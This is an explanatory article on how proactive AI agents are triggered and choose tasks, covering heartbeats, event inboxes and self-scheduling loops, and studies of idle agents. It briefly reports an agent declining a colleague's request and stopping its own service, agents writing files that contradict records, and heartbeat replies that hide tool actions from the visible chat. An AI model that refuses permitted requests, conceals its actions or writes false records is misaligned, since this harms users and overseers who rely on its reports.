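# How AI agents turn their own initiatives into visible actions

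## What it means for an agent to act without being asked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can cause actions and it receives the results. Most agents begin work when a person gives them a task. Since September 2026, several large companies have also offered agents that look for work themselves. Such an agent searches its user's mail, calendar and files for something that seems to need doing, then either tells the user about it or does it. An initiative is an aim that the agent proposes and nobody has requested. An unprompted action is one that the agent takes on its own initiative rather than in response to a request.

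### The loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. In *AI in 2026*, a newspaper survey of the year, Shivam gives the example of booking a flight. A chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the passenger approves.

The difference lies in the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness sends the model the task, the history so far and a description of the available tools. The model reasons about the next step, and its reply may include a tool call, which is a structured request such as a shell command to run or an email with its recipient and body. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. *AI Agentic Programming* (2025), a survey of coding agents, describes models that plan a sequence of writing, testing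 and debugging, and call compilers and test runners as they go. When a test fails, the harness returns the error message to the model, which can try a different fix in its next reply. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. One run lasts from when the agent starts until it stops.

The model therefore acts on the outside world only through the harness, and if the harness does not carry out a tool call, nothing happens. The model also does nothing between calls. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares language-model agents with older kinds of software agent, lists their reliance on prompts among the things that complicate genuine autonomy. Even an agent that seems to act spontaneously has received some input, such as a timer signal, an email, or the model's own last output, passed back to it by the harness.

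### Choosing the means and choosing the task

The word "autonomous" can mean that an agent chooses how to do a task or that it chooses the task itself, and product announcements tend not to distinguish the two. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI's July announcement of an agent inside ChatGPT, described it as "proactively choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills". The user set the task, such as analyzing three competitors and making a slide deck, and the agent chose how to do it, including which websites to read and what code to run. Academic writing often uses the word this way too. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of the field, describes language models as proactive because they can reason and plan "when asked".

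*Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines systems that anticipate needs, systems that plan and use tools, and systems that share the initiative with a user. It argues that in nearly all of them, proactivity means selecting actions within a task that someone has already framed. The paper criticizes such systems for never checking whether the frame is missing something, but its observation also shows that little of the earlier work on "proactive" agents concerns agents that choose the task.

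The dot, the personal agent that OpenAI launched in September 2026, acts without being asked. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, one early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. He authorised the sending, but the idea came from the agent, since nobody had asked it for an invoice.

A standing instruction can fall anywhere between a precise order and no order at all. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists, among other uses, watching for apartments that fit the user's budget, where the user has set the goal and the agent only decides when to act. It also lists catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, a task the user may never have thought of. A broader instruction leaves more of the choice of task to the agent, and one as broad as "be useful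 to me" leaves nearly all of it.

Acting without being asked changes what counts as a mistake. A user who asked for a slide deck can compare the result with the request, but an unprompted action has no request to compare it with and may be unwelcome even if the work is flawless. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an agent must correctly decide whether, when and how to act, and on what, as well as do the work itself well.

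### Covert steps and overt actions

Much of what an agent does in a run is covert, such as thinking, planning or saving a note to its private memory. An overt action changes something outside the agent that others could observe, such as sending an email, editing a shared file or completing a payment. Tool use alone does not make a step overt, since saving a private note also takes a tool call. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead counts any discrete operation as an action, whether it opens a file or sends a message, and reserves "behavior" for the larger pattern, which includes waiting and deliberately doing nothing.

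The move from covert to overt action matters to people other than the agent's user because only overt actions affect them. If an agent forms a hundred foolish initiatives overnight and they all end as private notes, it wastes only some computing time. A foolish email at the least takes up its recipient's attention, and the recipient may act on it before anyone can correct it. Silence can also do harm when a person relies on the agent for a warning, but that person has at least chosen to rely on it. A message to the agent's own user is overt but milder, because it reaches only someone who has signed up for such messages.

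Reading a web page, even for research, is a borderline case of action because it usually changes nothing on the page, but the site's operator can see the visit. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, this agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request it sends, so an operator who checks can tell which agent visited.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger is whatever starts a run. Oh and colleagues distinguish three: a user's ongoing request, an external event, and a review the agent does on its own. They do not list schedules separately, but enough products start runs on a schedule to justify a separate category.

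An agent with a user trigger starts when a person writes to it, as the ChatGPT agent of 2025 does. This is the lowest degree of initiative, though not always zero, because an agent may come across another task while working on the first. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a researcher works on the main experiments for a paper while the agent identifies further tests and a summary that the paper still lacks.

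An event trigger is something that happens in the agent's surroundings and prompts it to act. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *OpenAI, Meta'nın Muse yapay zekasına rakip Dots'u tanıttı*, reports that a dot can pick up a software bug alert in the workplace chat service Slack and begin to investigate. The alert sets the timing and suggests the task, but the agent decides whether to work on it and how much.

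A schedule can start an agent without a new request, though someone has decided beforehand what the agent will do. ChatGPT agent could already repeat a task on a schedule, as ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* notes. Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal agent, sends its user a short brief each morning, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026).

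The highest degree of initiative is the agent's own review, in which it looks for useful work even though nothing in particular has happened. OpenAI calls this "proactive research" in dots and gives the agent only read access to connected apps while it searches.

The categories are harder to separate when one looks at how agents are run. Anthropic writes that Claude Duet keeps tabs on the user's apps throughout the day, which suggests that events in those apps trigger it. The Egyptian news site elbalad.news, in *أنثروبيك تطلق سلاحها الجديد*, reports that the app checks them every few hours to conserve the user's usage allowance. If so, what looks to the user like a prompt reaction to an email would be a scheduled review. A harness can also start a new run whenever the last one ends, with no outside trigger. Knowing what started an unprompted run therefore does not establish where the task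 came from, or vice versa.

### The definition of proactivity

Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that occurs without an explicit request and is meant to fill gaps in a user's needs, opportunities or problems. They trace half of this definition to research on personal assistants, which supplied the idea of anticipating what a user will want. The other half goes back to an influential paper, Wooldridge and Jennings's *Intelligent agents* (1995), which lists four properties of an agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. A reactive agent perceives its environment and responds in time to changes. A pro-active agent can also "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

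That phrase doesn't specify where the goal comes from. Wooldridge's lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* are more explicit, describing pro-activeness as "generating and attempting to achieve goals". The older definition therefore included the freedom to choose a task, by generating a goal, as well as the freedom to choose how to achieve it, and neither version mentions a user.

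Oh and colleagues include the user in their definition, which makes it suited to designing assistants but also narrows it. An agent that writes to a stranger because a subject in its own notes led there has taken an initiative, but it is proactive in their sense only if the letter was meant to help its user. Two other lines of work don't have this restriction. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) ties proactive behaviour to the agent's own upkeep, since an agent without it risks running out of resources or losing the trust of other agents. Research on employees, as Kaur and colleagues summarise it, treats proactive behaviour as self-initiated, future-oriented action that is taken without explicit directives and deliberately departs from a prescribed role. This definition doesn't require anyone to benefit, and the same research finds that such behaviour can bring conflict and inefficiency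 as well as better performance.

The narrower wording is also difficult to apply in practice, because it is hard to establish whether a language model "intended" an action to meet a user's need, and people could argue about this after every incident. It is usually possible to look up whether anyone requested the action. The term "unprompted action" depends only on whether there was a request, so it covers both the helpful invoice and the letter to the stranger.

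### The assistants on the market in late 2026

Three always-on assistants from large companies dominate the coverage. One is Muse, which Meta released in September 2026. It has its own virtual machine and browser and is free to use, but Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Siegler's *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) reports that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch.

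OpenAI's dots followed on 29 September, at first only for the more expensive subscriptions. On 2 December the company opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that Plus costs $20 a month and that OpenAI gave no date for bringing dots to free accounts.

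Claude Duet is the least widely available of the three. Anthropic opened a research preview by waitlist to some paying subscribers in the United States on 21 October and later brought it to India. People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India* describes a waitlist there for individuals and test versions for firms. At the start of December, neither Muse nor Claude Duet was available in Europe, according to a German press-agency report, Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026). Google and Apple also announced agents during the year, Gemini Intelligence and Siri AI, but Shivam describes them mostly as automating tasks across apps, not looking for tasks.

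Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced this direction some months before dots appeared. At a company event for business customers, he divided AI products into three phases, starting with chat, then agents such as the coding tool Codex, then something that runs in the background all the time. "I bet what comes next will be this idea of constantly running proactive AI," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*. He argued that most people do not know what to ask an AI system for, so the system should work that out from a company's data and be useful. Altman is arguing for letting the system choose the task, and he has a commercial interest in doing so because OpenAI has such a product to sell.

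There is still little evidence that users want agents to act without being asked. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics about agents, says she set up a dot without giving it a task and was amazed by the notifications she received. Siegler, who also views these assistants favourably, thinks most people still have no idea what to do with them. The computing they require is another obstacle. Altman told Ortiz that this was part of the reason dots first went to so few subscribers, and an agent uses computing even when it reviews everything and finds nothing.

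### From trigger to record

Oh and colleagues break one step of a proactive agent's work into three operations. The first condenses the context $C$, meaning past conversation, memory and recent events, into a picture $S$ of the user and the situation, such as what the user is working on and which deadlines are near:

$$S = f(C).$$

In the second, the model and harness together select an action $A$ in the light of both:

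$$A \sim P(\text{action} \mid S, C).$$

The tilde means that the selection is a draw from a set of probabilities, so the same context can lead to different actions on different nights. Taking no further action is one of the options. The third operation adds the action and whatever the agent observes afterwards, $O$, to the old context, which gives the context for the next step:

$$C_{\text{next}} = g(C, A, O).$$

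These operations start with a context the agent already has and end with a context for its own later use. Tracing an unprompted action also requires knowing what started the run and having a record that a person can read. With these additions, the action passes through six stages, which the forgotten invoice can illustrate.

1. The trigger starts a run. For the invoice this was presumably a background review, since Tom's Guide presents the case as an example of proactive research.
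2. An initiative forms: the user has not billed a publication for an article, and the agent proposes to do so.
3. A decision follows on whether to act, ask, wait or drop the matter. The dot prepared the invoice and asked.
4. After the approval, the model issues a tool call to send the invoice, and the harness carries it out.
5. The effect is a bill at the publication, where somebody who has never dealt with the agent now has to respond to it.
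6. The record, or action log, keeps the trigger, thoughts, tool calls, results and approvals in order of time, so that a person can later work out why the bill went out.

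## What starts the agent when nobody has written to it

A language model does nothing until the harness calls it, so an agent can only find a forgotten invoice at night if software makes that call without a person. Developers mostly have the agent wait for events, check for work at fixed intervals, or run in a loop where the end of each run sets up the next. The choice affects how soon the agent reacts, what it costs to run, what it misses, and how easily someone can later find out why it was running.

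### An inbox for events

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers from November, points out that "always-on" describes only the user's experience. The agent is asleep most of the time, meaning that nothing is calling the model and its use costs nothing. When an event arrives, such as an email or a notice from a code repository, the harness opens a session (the transcript of messages and tool calls), and the model works on the event until it has finished. The harness then saves what later runs will need, and the agent goes back to sleep.

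Anthropic warns that if every source calls the agent directly, two events arriving together can start competing runs. Suppose a client emails to ask to move a meeting to Thursday, while a calendar alert shows that Thursday is now full. Each event starts a run, both runs load the same notes, and neither has access to the other's work. One accepts Thursday, the other proposes Friday, and whichever run saves its notes last may overwrite the other's.

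A crash can also lose an event that goes straight to the agent. The event may exist only in the memory of the process that received it, in which case it is gone unless the sender tries again. *Long-running agents*, the cloud company Cloudflare's documentation for its agent platform, lists variables in memory, running timers and unfinished web requests among the things lost when the platform shuts an agent down. Whatever the agent has written to its database survives.

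Anthropic therefore puts an inbox between the sources and the agent. The simplest version is a durable list of events, usually a database table, that a handler writes to and a worker reads from.

```
when a source sends an event:
    if the inbox does not already hold this event:
        write it to the inbox as "waiting"

worker, repeat forever:
    event = next waiting event      # sleeps while there is none
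    state = load saved state
    result = run_agent(state, event)
    save the new state
    mark event as "done"
```

The handler does very little, so little in it can fail. Once it has written the event to the table, the event survives a crash of the agent. The worker takes one event at a time. The calendar alert now goes to a second run, which starts with the notes from the first and can correct the mistake.

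This only works if a single worker serves the agent or several workers coordinate. The Typical Set's blog post *your agent framework is a chatbot* recommends leases, in which a worker reserves an event for a limited time and keeps renewing the reservation while it works. If the worker fails, the reservation expires and another worker can take the event. Locks on shared data prevent two agents from changing it at the same time.

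During recovery, the second worker could resend an email that the first worker sent before it failed. Outside services also repeat an event if they receive no confirmation. Cloudflare handles these repeated events with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the platform recognise a job it has already accepted. A half-finished run also needs a safeguard where messages are sent, and Anthropic's design uses an outbox there.

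However, an inbox only receives events, and no service sends an alert when nobody has billed a publication. The agent has to look for the forgotten invoice, and something has to trigger that search. Anthropic's guide includes timers among its core components for waking an agent, and a timer can put an event in the inbox like any other source.

### A check every half hour

OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, uses such a timer for its background work. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation, as of July 2026, lists a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some login methods for Anthropic's models. Users can write a short checklist in the file HEARTBEAT.md. The sample checklist has the agent scan the inboxes for anything urgent and, when a task is blocked, write down what is missing and ask about it next time.

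At each heartbeat, the harness sends the model a fixed prompt with instructions to read the file, if there is one, and follow it strictly. The prompt also includes the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats" and an instruction to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention.

```
every 30 minutes:
    if outside active hours: skip
    if the agent is busy: try again later
    if HEARTBEAT.md exists but is empty: skip
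    if it lists timed tasks and none is due: skip

    reply = run_agent(history, heartbeat prompt)

    if reply starts or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK
       and at most 300 other characters remain:
        drop the reply
    else:
        deliver it to the chosen channel, if any
```

The tests at the top are ordinary code, so skipping a heartbeat doesn't require a model call. A user can give each task its own interval, such as 30 minutes for urgent email and two hours for the calendar, and the harness then includes only the tasks that are due.

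An empty checklist file stops the run, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Users may not expect that deleting the checklist to quiet the agent gives it more freedom.

HEARTBEAT_OK suppresses the message to the user but has no effect on tool calls the agent has already made. The chat history hides both the heartbeat prompt and a bare HEARTBEAT_OK, although the underlying transcript can still contain them. If an agent changed several files and then replied with only HEARTBEAT_OK, the visible chat would show nothing from that run.

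In what appears to be a newer version of the documentation, the heartbeat is an ordinary scheduled job that the user can edit or delete. The usual interval is still 30 minutes, but the checklist is now called "scratch" and the agent answers NO_REPLY to stay silent. OpenClaw now sends alerts to the owner's direct messages by default, whereas the July version sent nothing externally unless the user chose a channel.

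Other harnesses differ in how much context the agent has when the timer fires. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, part of the Hermes agent's documentation, describes a heartbeat that continues an existing conversation with all its context. For separate jobs, Hermes uses cron, a Unix-style scheduler, and starts each one in a fresh session. The scheduled agents in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* also start a new session each time, which suits a nightly data sync better than a long-running concern.

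### A loop that schedules itself

A continuous loop starts the agent without an event or a checklist. Laude's *Headlong* (2026), written for the August launch of a harness by the Laude Institute and MIT, describes an agent that keeps producing thoughts whether or not anyone is talking to it. The core prompt is, in essence, "choose the next thought given your past thoughts". A thought may contain shell commands, which the harness runs immediately. When a reply contains no more commands or marks the result as final, the run ends and schedules the next one.

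```
pause = 5 seconds

run():
    thought = ask_model("choose the next thought", stream)
    carry out any shell commands in it
    add the thought and the results to the stream
    schedule run() after the pause
    pause = min(2 * pause, cap)

when a message arrives:
    add it to the stream            # one more observation
    pause = 5 seconds
    bring the next run() forward to now
```

A message from a person joins the stream as another observation, alongside whatever the agent was already thinking about, rather than opening a session. The agent decides whether and when to answer. Laude's staff share one such agent, Audel, over Slack and other chat services. When a colleague asked Audel to pass on a message, it declined. A status line showed that it had read the follow-up and chosen not to answer.

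According to Laude the agent is "never asleep", but the model is idle between thoughts here too, and the pauses lengthen when nobody writes. They go from 5 seconds to 10 and then 20, doubling until they reach a cap that the operator can set. If $D$ is the cap, the pause after the $n$-th undisturbed thought is

$$d_n = \min(5 \cdot 2^{\,n-1}, D) \text{ seconds}.$$

If the cap were 160 seconds, for example, the agent would pause for 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds, 155 seconds in all, before its first 160-second pause. If thoughts took no time, the agent would have 720 an hour with constant 5-second pauses and only 22 or 23 with 160-second pauses. A message resets the sequence, and the next thought follows without a pause.

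Even with this slowing, Laude estimates that Audel's background thinking costs $1 to $2 an hour with GLM or Grok models, or $24 to $48 a day and $720 to $1,440 over 30 days. One day costs more than a month of ChatGPT Plus, although a whole team shares Audel. The estimate depends on Laude's settings, and a more expensive model or a lower cap would raise it. The project's README advises operators to give Headlong a separate model account key with a spending limit.

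With a high enough cap, an idle Headlong agent would wake about as often as OpenClaw's. The two would then differ only in the prompt the model receives on waking. OpenClaw's prompt refers to a checklist and includes an instruction to leave old tasks alone, while Headlong's is a request for a next thought on any subject.

### What happens when the chain breaks

If each run schedules the next, one failure can end the whole series. Audel accidentally stopped its own service three times, and nothing restarted it. Laude then added a guard that blocks any attempt by Audel to stop the service.

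Anthropic's *scheduled tasks*, documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a looser version of the same arrangement. The user can let the model choose when to wake next, from one minute to one hour ahead, and the model gives its reason for the delay. If a run ends without scheduling a wake-up or stopping the loop, the harness schedules a wake-up about 20 minutes later. But if the program isn't running when a background loop's wake-up is due, that loop stops until someone asks the agent to continue.

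The engineer sepher (2026), in *Day 23｜排程與看門狗*, compares this to an alarm clock locked in the room with the sleeper, where a collapse would bury the clock too. sepher also objects to the one-hour maximum, because an agent that only needs to look again in half a day has to wake about a dozen times, and each time is a full run. sepher concludes that scheduling should stay outside the agent, in a separate program that starts a fresh process each time. The practical evidence is limited, because a schedule started only 34 of the 806 such runs in sepher's log and a person launched the other 772.

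The objection is strongest when the wake-up depends on the agent's own process. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes timers that the platform stores in a database, where they survive a restart. In Amp's *Right on Schedule*, an announcement from the maker of a coding agent, agents set their own schedules and resume later with their history intact. An agent can therefore choose when to wake while other software stores the timer, which answers sepher's worry about crashes.

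### Delay, cost and missed events

The designs have different weaknesses, as the table shows. The figures for the heartbeat assume OpenClaw's 30-minute default with no skipped runs.

| | Event inbox | Heartbeat | Headlong's loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Short, if a worker is free | 15 minutes on average, 30 at most | Next thought at once after a message; other changes wait until the agent looks |
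| Cost when nothing happens | Close to zero | 48 runs a day | $24 to $48 a day at Laude's settings |
| What it can miss | Anything without a connected source, or that fails to happen | Changes that come and go between checks | Changes the agent never looks for |
| Why a run began | A particular event | The timer fired | The previous run ended, or a message arrived |

The average of 15 minutes assumes that events are equally likely at any point in the interval. Active hours can make the wait much longer, since the agent will not see an email that arrives just after its last evening check until morning. Claude Code also deliberately delays most recurring tasks by up to half the gap between runs, and at most 30 minutes, so that its users' agents do not all call Anthropic's servers at once.

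The amount of text the model reads at each check affects cost as much as the number of checks does. An earlier copy of the heartbeat documentation, from April, estimates that a run with the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, and that a run in a fresh session uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 runs a day, that is 4.8 million tokens with the history and 96,000 to 240,000 without it. However, in a fresh session the agent can't see the history, where it might have found an unfinished matter. OpenClaw also suggests using a cheaper model for these checks.

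For an agent with little to do, starting a run only when an email arrives uses the least computing power. Cloudflare calculates that of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need computing power at any moment. When the mailbox is busy, heartbeats use less, because each one can deal with several emails at once. If 200 emails a day each start a run, the agent runs more often than it would with 48 heartbeats.

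Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in always-on agents partly to falling prices. Switching from its Opus 5 model to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and saved about 40% on ordinary work. These figures are for work the agent completes, but runs that find nothing to do can account for much of the cost of background checking.

A heartbeat can find an event that happened between checks if the event left something behind. An email that arrives at 10:05 is still in the mailbox at 10:30, but a website that fails at 10:05 and recovers at 10:20 may leave nothing for the agent to find. The checks themselves can also be missed. When Claude Code has been busy through several scheduled times, it runs the task once afterwards and does not make up the rest. One run is enough to check the current state of the mailbox, but not for a job that should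 produce a separate report each time.

### Saying why a run began

An outsider can most easily tell what started a run when the agent has an inbox, because the event was stored before the run began. Even then, the transcript can be misleading. Cloudflare's *Autonomous responses* shows a notice from an outside service entering the conversation with the role "user", just as a person's message would. OpenClaw and Hermes also send their heartbeat prompts as user messages. Someone who reads only the transcript may conclude that a person asked for the work when a timer triggered it.

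Recording the source separately solves this. In a trigger specification from the software project Grida, the harness authenticates each source before accepting anything from it, checks that the source is allowed to wake this particular session, and records where the trigger came from. The harness identifies a genuine timer by its registration in the harness's own durable store. It can discard duplicate triggers on arrival, but every trigger it accepts must have an outcome that people can inspect.

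With a heartbeat, a timer starts every run, so knowing that it fired explains little about a particular run. The checklist usually explains more, but only if somebody kept the version in use at the time, since users can ask the agent to rewrite the file. Headlong keeps a timestamped log of the agent's thoughts, but nearly every idle run began because the previous one ended. An outsider who wants to know why Audel took up a subject may therefore have to read back through hours of earlier thoughts.

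### Whether a developer's timer makes the action less the agent's own

When a developer's timer wakes an agent, the timer mainly determines when the agent acts. If it went off ten minutes later, the agent would probably still find the same forgotten invoice. If the developer changed the checklist, the agent might do something quite different. The agent wouldn't have run without the timer, which the developer set up long before, but that alone doesn't seem to show that the agent took no initiative.

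In OpenClaw, the same 30-minute timer can start two kinds of run. If the checklist tells the agent to look for meetings that need preparation, the agent is carrying out a request when it sends a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. If there is no checklist and the agent decides to reorganise a folder, the action is unprompted because nobody requested it.

In Claude Code, the model can choose when to wake up, but the built-in prompt for these loops limits it to unfinished work, the current proposed code change and some cleanup, and rules out new initiatives. An agent can therefore control when it runs without choosing what it works on, or the reverse.

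Headlong's loop doesn't necessarily make the agent more independent, even though each wake-up comes from the agent's own previous run. Developers wrote the loop, and a formula sets the length of the idle pauses. Waking without an outside trigger also doesn't make the agent any more the author of what it does next.

The wording of the wake-up prompt is a harder problem than the timer. A question in the user's place about whether anything needs attention is already a mild request to find something, and a model trained to help users may find something in response. OpenClaw still describes its default prompt as "intentionally broad" and mentions a nudge to check on the user during the day, though the prompt it now prints doesn't include one. If a prompt did include such a nudge, the agent's friendly "anything you need?" would be at least partly the developer's idea.

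A practical test is whether someone who had read only the prompt and the checklist could have predicted the action. If the checklist mentions urgent email, that reader could easily predict an alert about an urgent email. They could not predict a letter to a stranger about something in the agent's notes, so it makes sense to call that letter the agent's own. The test only identifies where the task came from. The developer is still responsible for choosing to wake a model every half hour and give it an email account.

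## Where the agent's initiatives come from

A timer can start an agent at three in the morning, but it doesn't determine whether the agent then works on an unbilled article or an essay about ant colonies. A language model can draw the content of an initiative only from its training, which shaped how it tends to continue any text, and from the text the harness sends it on that occasion. That text usually includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), memory saved from earlier runs, and recent input such as new emails and tool results.

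How much each source contributes depends on the situation. An agent that is allowed to do as it likes but has nothing to read has little to draw on besides its training and the prompt. Recent input matters most when an agent searches a mailbox for trouble, and memory matters most when it returns to an aim from last week.

### An agent with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models from four companies no task and observed what they did. He ran each model three times, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles each. In each cycle, the model could think, use its tools and write a final response, which the harness then fed back to it.

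```
note = none
repeat 10 times:
    reply = run_agent(system prompt, history, note)
    note = reply          # the model's own text is its next input
```

The agent had few tools. It could store, read, search and delete notes in a memory that lasted across cycles, and send messages to the human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. It could not run code or change anything outside the system. The prompt described the agent as autonomous and designed for "continuous exploration", and included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". It also explained the cycles and the memory, instructed the agent to choose proactively what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!"

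Szeider found three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it, which he calls systematic production. In four, it experimented on its own workings (methodological self-inquiry), and in seven, it philosophised about its own nature (recursive conceptualisation).

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
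| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Some of the projects became very specific. One o3 agent decided to build a knowledge base and picked ant colonies as its first subject. While looking at how ant-inspired routing algorithms fail, it proposed a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad paths. Over the following cycles it wrote pseudocode, analysed a toy network with two paths and drafted a simulation in Python. Since it couldn't run the program, it spent the last cycle working through the code step by step and found four bugs.

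A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own actions. It predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. It then revised the experiment to predict only the general type of action. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after someone replaces every plank, and applied it to its own identity.

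No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the end. However, the agents had only a notebook and a message tool, so they had few ways to try.

### What the prompt and the operator supplied

The agents had no files, no news and no user's affairs to work on. The most distinctive information they received was about themselves. They were told that they existed in cycles, that the harness would call them again with their own thoughts, and that their memories would last. It is therefore not very surprising that in 11 of the 18 runs they focused on themselves.

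The operator's replies also influenced the themes the agents chose. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the experiment was meant to show what "emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The Opus agent asked the operator about the "win condition" of their exchange, and he answered that the game couldn't be infinite because he was mortal. The agent focused its closing reflections on finitude.

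The o3 agents, which all worked on projects, sent an average of 0.7 messages per run. Opus sent 7.7 and Sonnet 8.3, and in all their runs the agents examined themselves. Perhaps an agent that is examining itself has more to ask, or perhaps the answers kept the self-examination going, but the data can't show which. Szeider also warns that ten cycles may be too short to show how such behaviour develops.

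### The same freedom with files to read

A later experiment gave agents something to work on. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models, mostly small or older ones, in folders that imitate the records of a public service, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's ward planning. The folders contain unfinished work, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. Only the agent changes anything in them, so new events can't explain what it does. One of the three open-ended prompts was "Do what you want."

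The agents opened the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of the runs, they wrote no file and continued until they reached the limit on turns or time. In an earlier sandbox with almost nothing in it, the same models produced something in 16.0% of runs, so having real work available made little difference overall.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. In Szeider's, it did what it called "first-person cognitive science" and invented a vocabulary for inner experience. In the experiment with public-service files, it produced something in 32.2% of runs, typically a single summary after reading each file once. Both prompts allowed it to do what it wanted, but its initiatives differed, as did the rest of the wording and the surroundings.

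The two studies measure different things. Szeider classified pages of reflection as behaviour, while Kozachek and Srivastava looked for files and self-chosen tasks. Their agents also couldn't contact a person. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and since it couldn't ask for one, such a run could end up in the idle group.

The idleness also does not seem to be a fixed property of language models. Kozachek and Srivastava later added the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved much as before. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Sonnet 4 by then, took up some of the unfinished business in 87% of its runs. In 35% of them it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

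### Searching for a problem nobody has mentioned

The personal assistants of late 2026 have a narrower job than Szeider's agents, because they look for things their user would want done. To notice that the user forgot to send an invoice, an agent might have to connect an editor's email accepting an article with the absence of any bill in the user's files, since no single document shows the problem.

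*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a benchmark that tests this ability. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate 1,000 fictional cases from 235 professional profiles. In each case, the model receives about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents (some 108,000 tokens), with a description of a fictional professional's job, colleagues and working habits. The material contains one hidden problem, and the evidence for it often lies in several documents.

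The model has to list the relevant documents, describe the problem and choose one of about 25 actions, filling in details such as the recipient. For example, if some documentation is missing, the right action might be to remind the person responsible for it, while escalating to management would be plausible but wrong.

For the search, the benchmark combines precision $P$, the share of listed documents that are relevant, with recall $R$, the share of relevant documents that the model lists:

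$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

GPT-5 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.59, which gives 0.65. Another language model graded the descriptions of the problem and the details of the actions, with half marks for partly correct answers. These are the results for a selection of the models, all from 2025:

| Model | Search | Describing the problem | Choosing and specifying the action |
|---|---|---|---|
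| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

When models misdescribed the problem, they usually identified the wrong root cause, and in roughly half to three quarters of these failures they named the wrong person. An assistant that names the wrong person could send a reminder to a colleague who finished the work last week.

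GPT-4.1-mini described the problem as well as GPT-5 did, despite finding far fewer of the documents. It may have guessed from the job description and from training data about offices, where overdue reviews and missing paperwork are common. The guess wasn't enough to act on, and GPT-4.1-mini scored half as high as GPT-5 for the action. An initiative can therefore sound well informed even when it comes more from training than from the user's mail.

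The models in the table were given every document, which wouldn't be possible with years of email. Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent designs that had to find documents with search tools. All three used GPT-5-mini, which performed about as well as GPT-5 when given every document, but none scored above 0.11 for the action. An agent looking for an unknown problem doesn't yet know what to search for.

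Three human annotators averaged 0.71 for describing the problem and 0.67 for the action, but they worked from summaries of about 1,000 tokens with the irrelevant documents removed. Their scores suggest that the cases make sense, but don't show whether people would beat the models on the full material. Every case in PROBE contains a problem, so a model never has to conclude that nothing needs doing, as a real assistant often would.

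### Preparing for the next request

An agent can also infer a need from what the user has just been doing. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, which works between a user's messages. ProAct uses the conversation and its memory to predict what the user will need next, then gathers material in advance.

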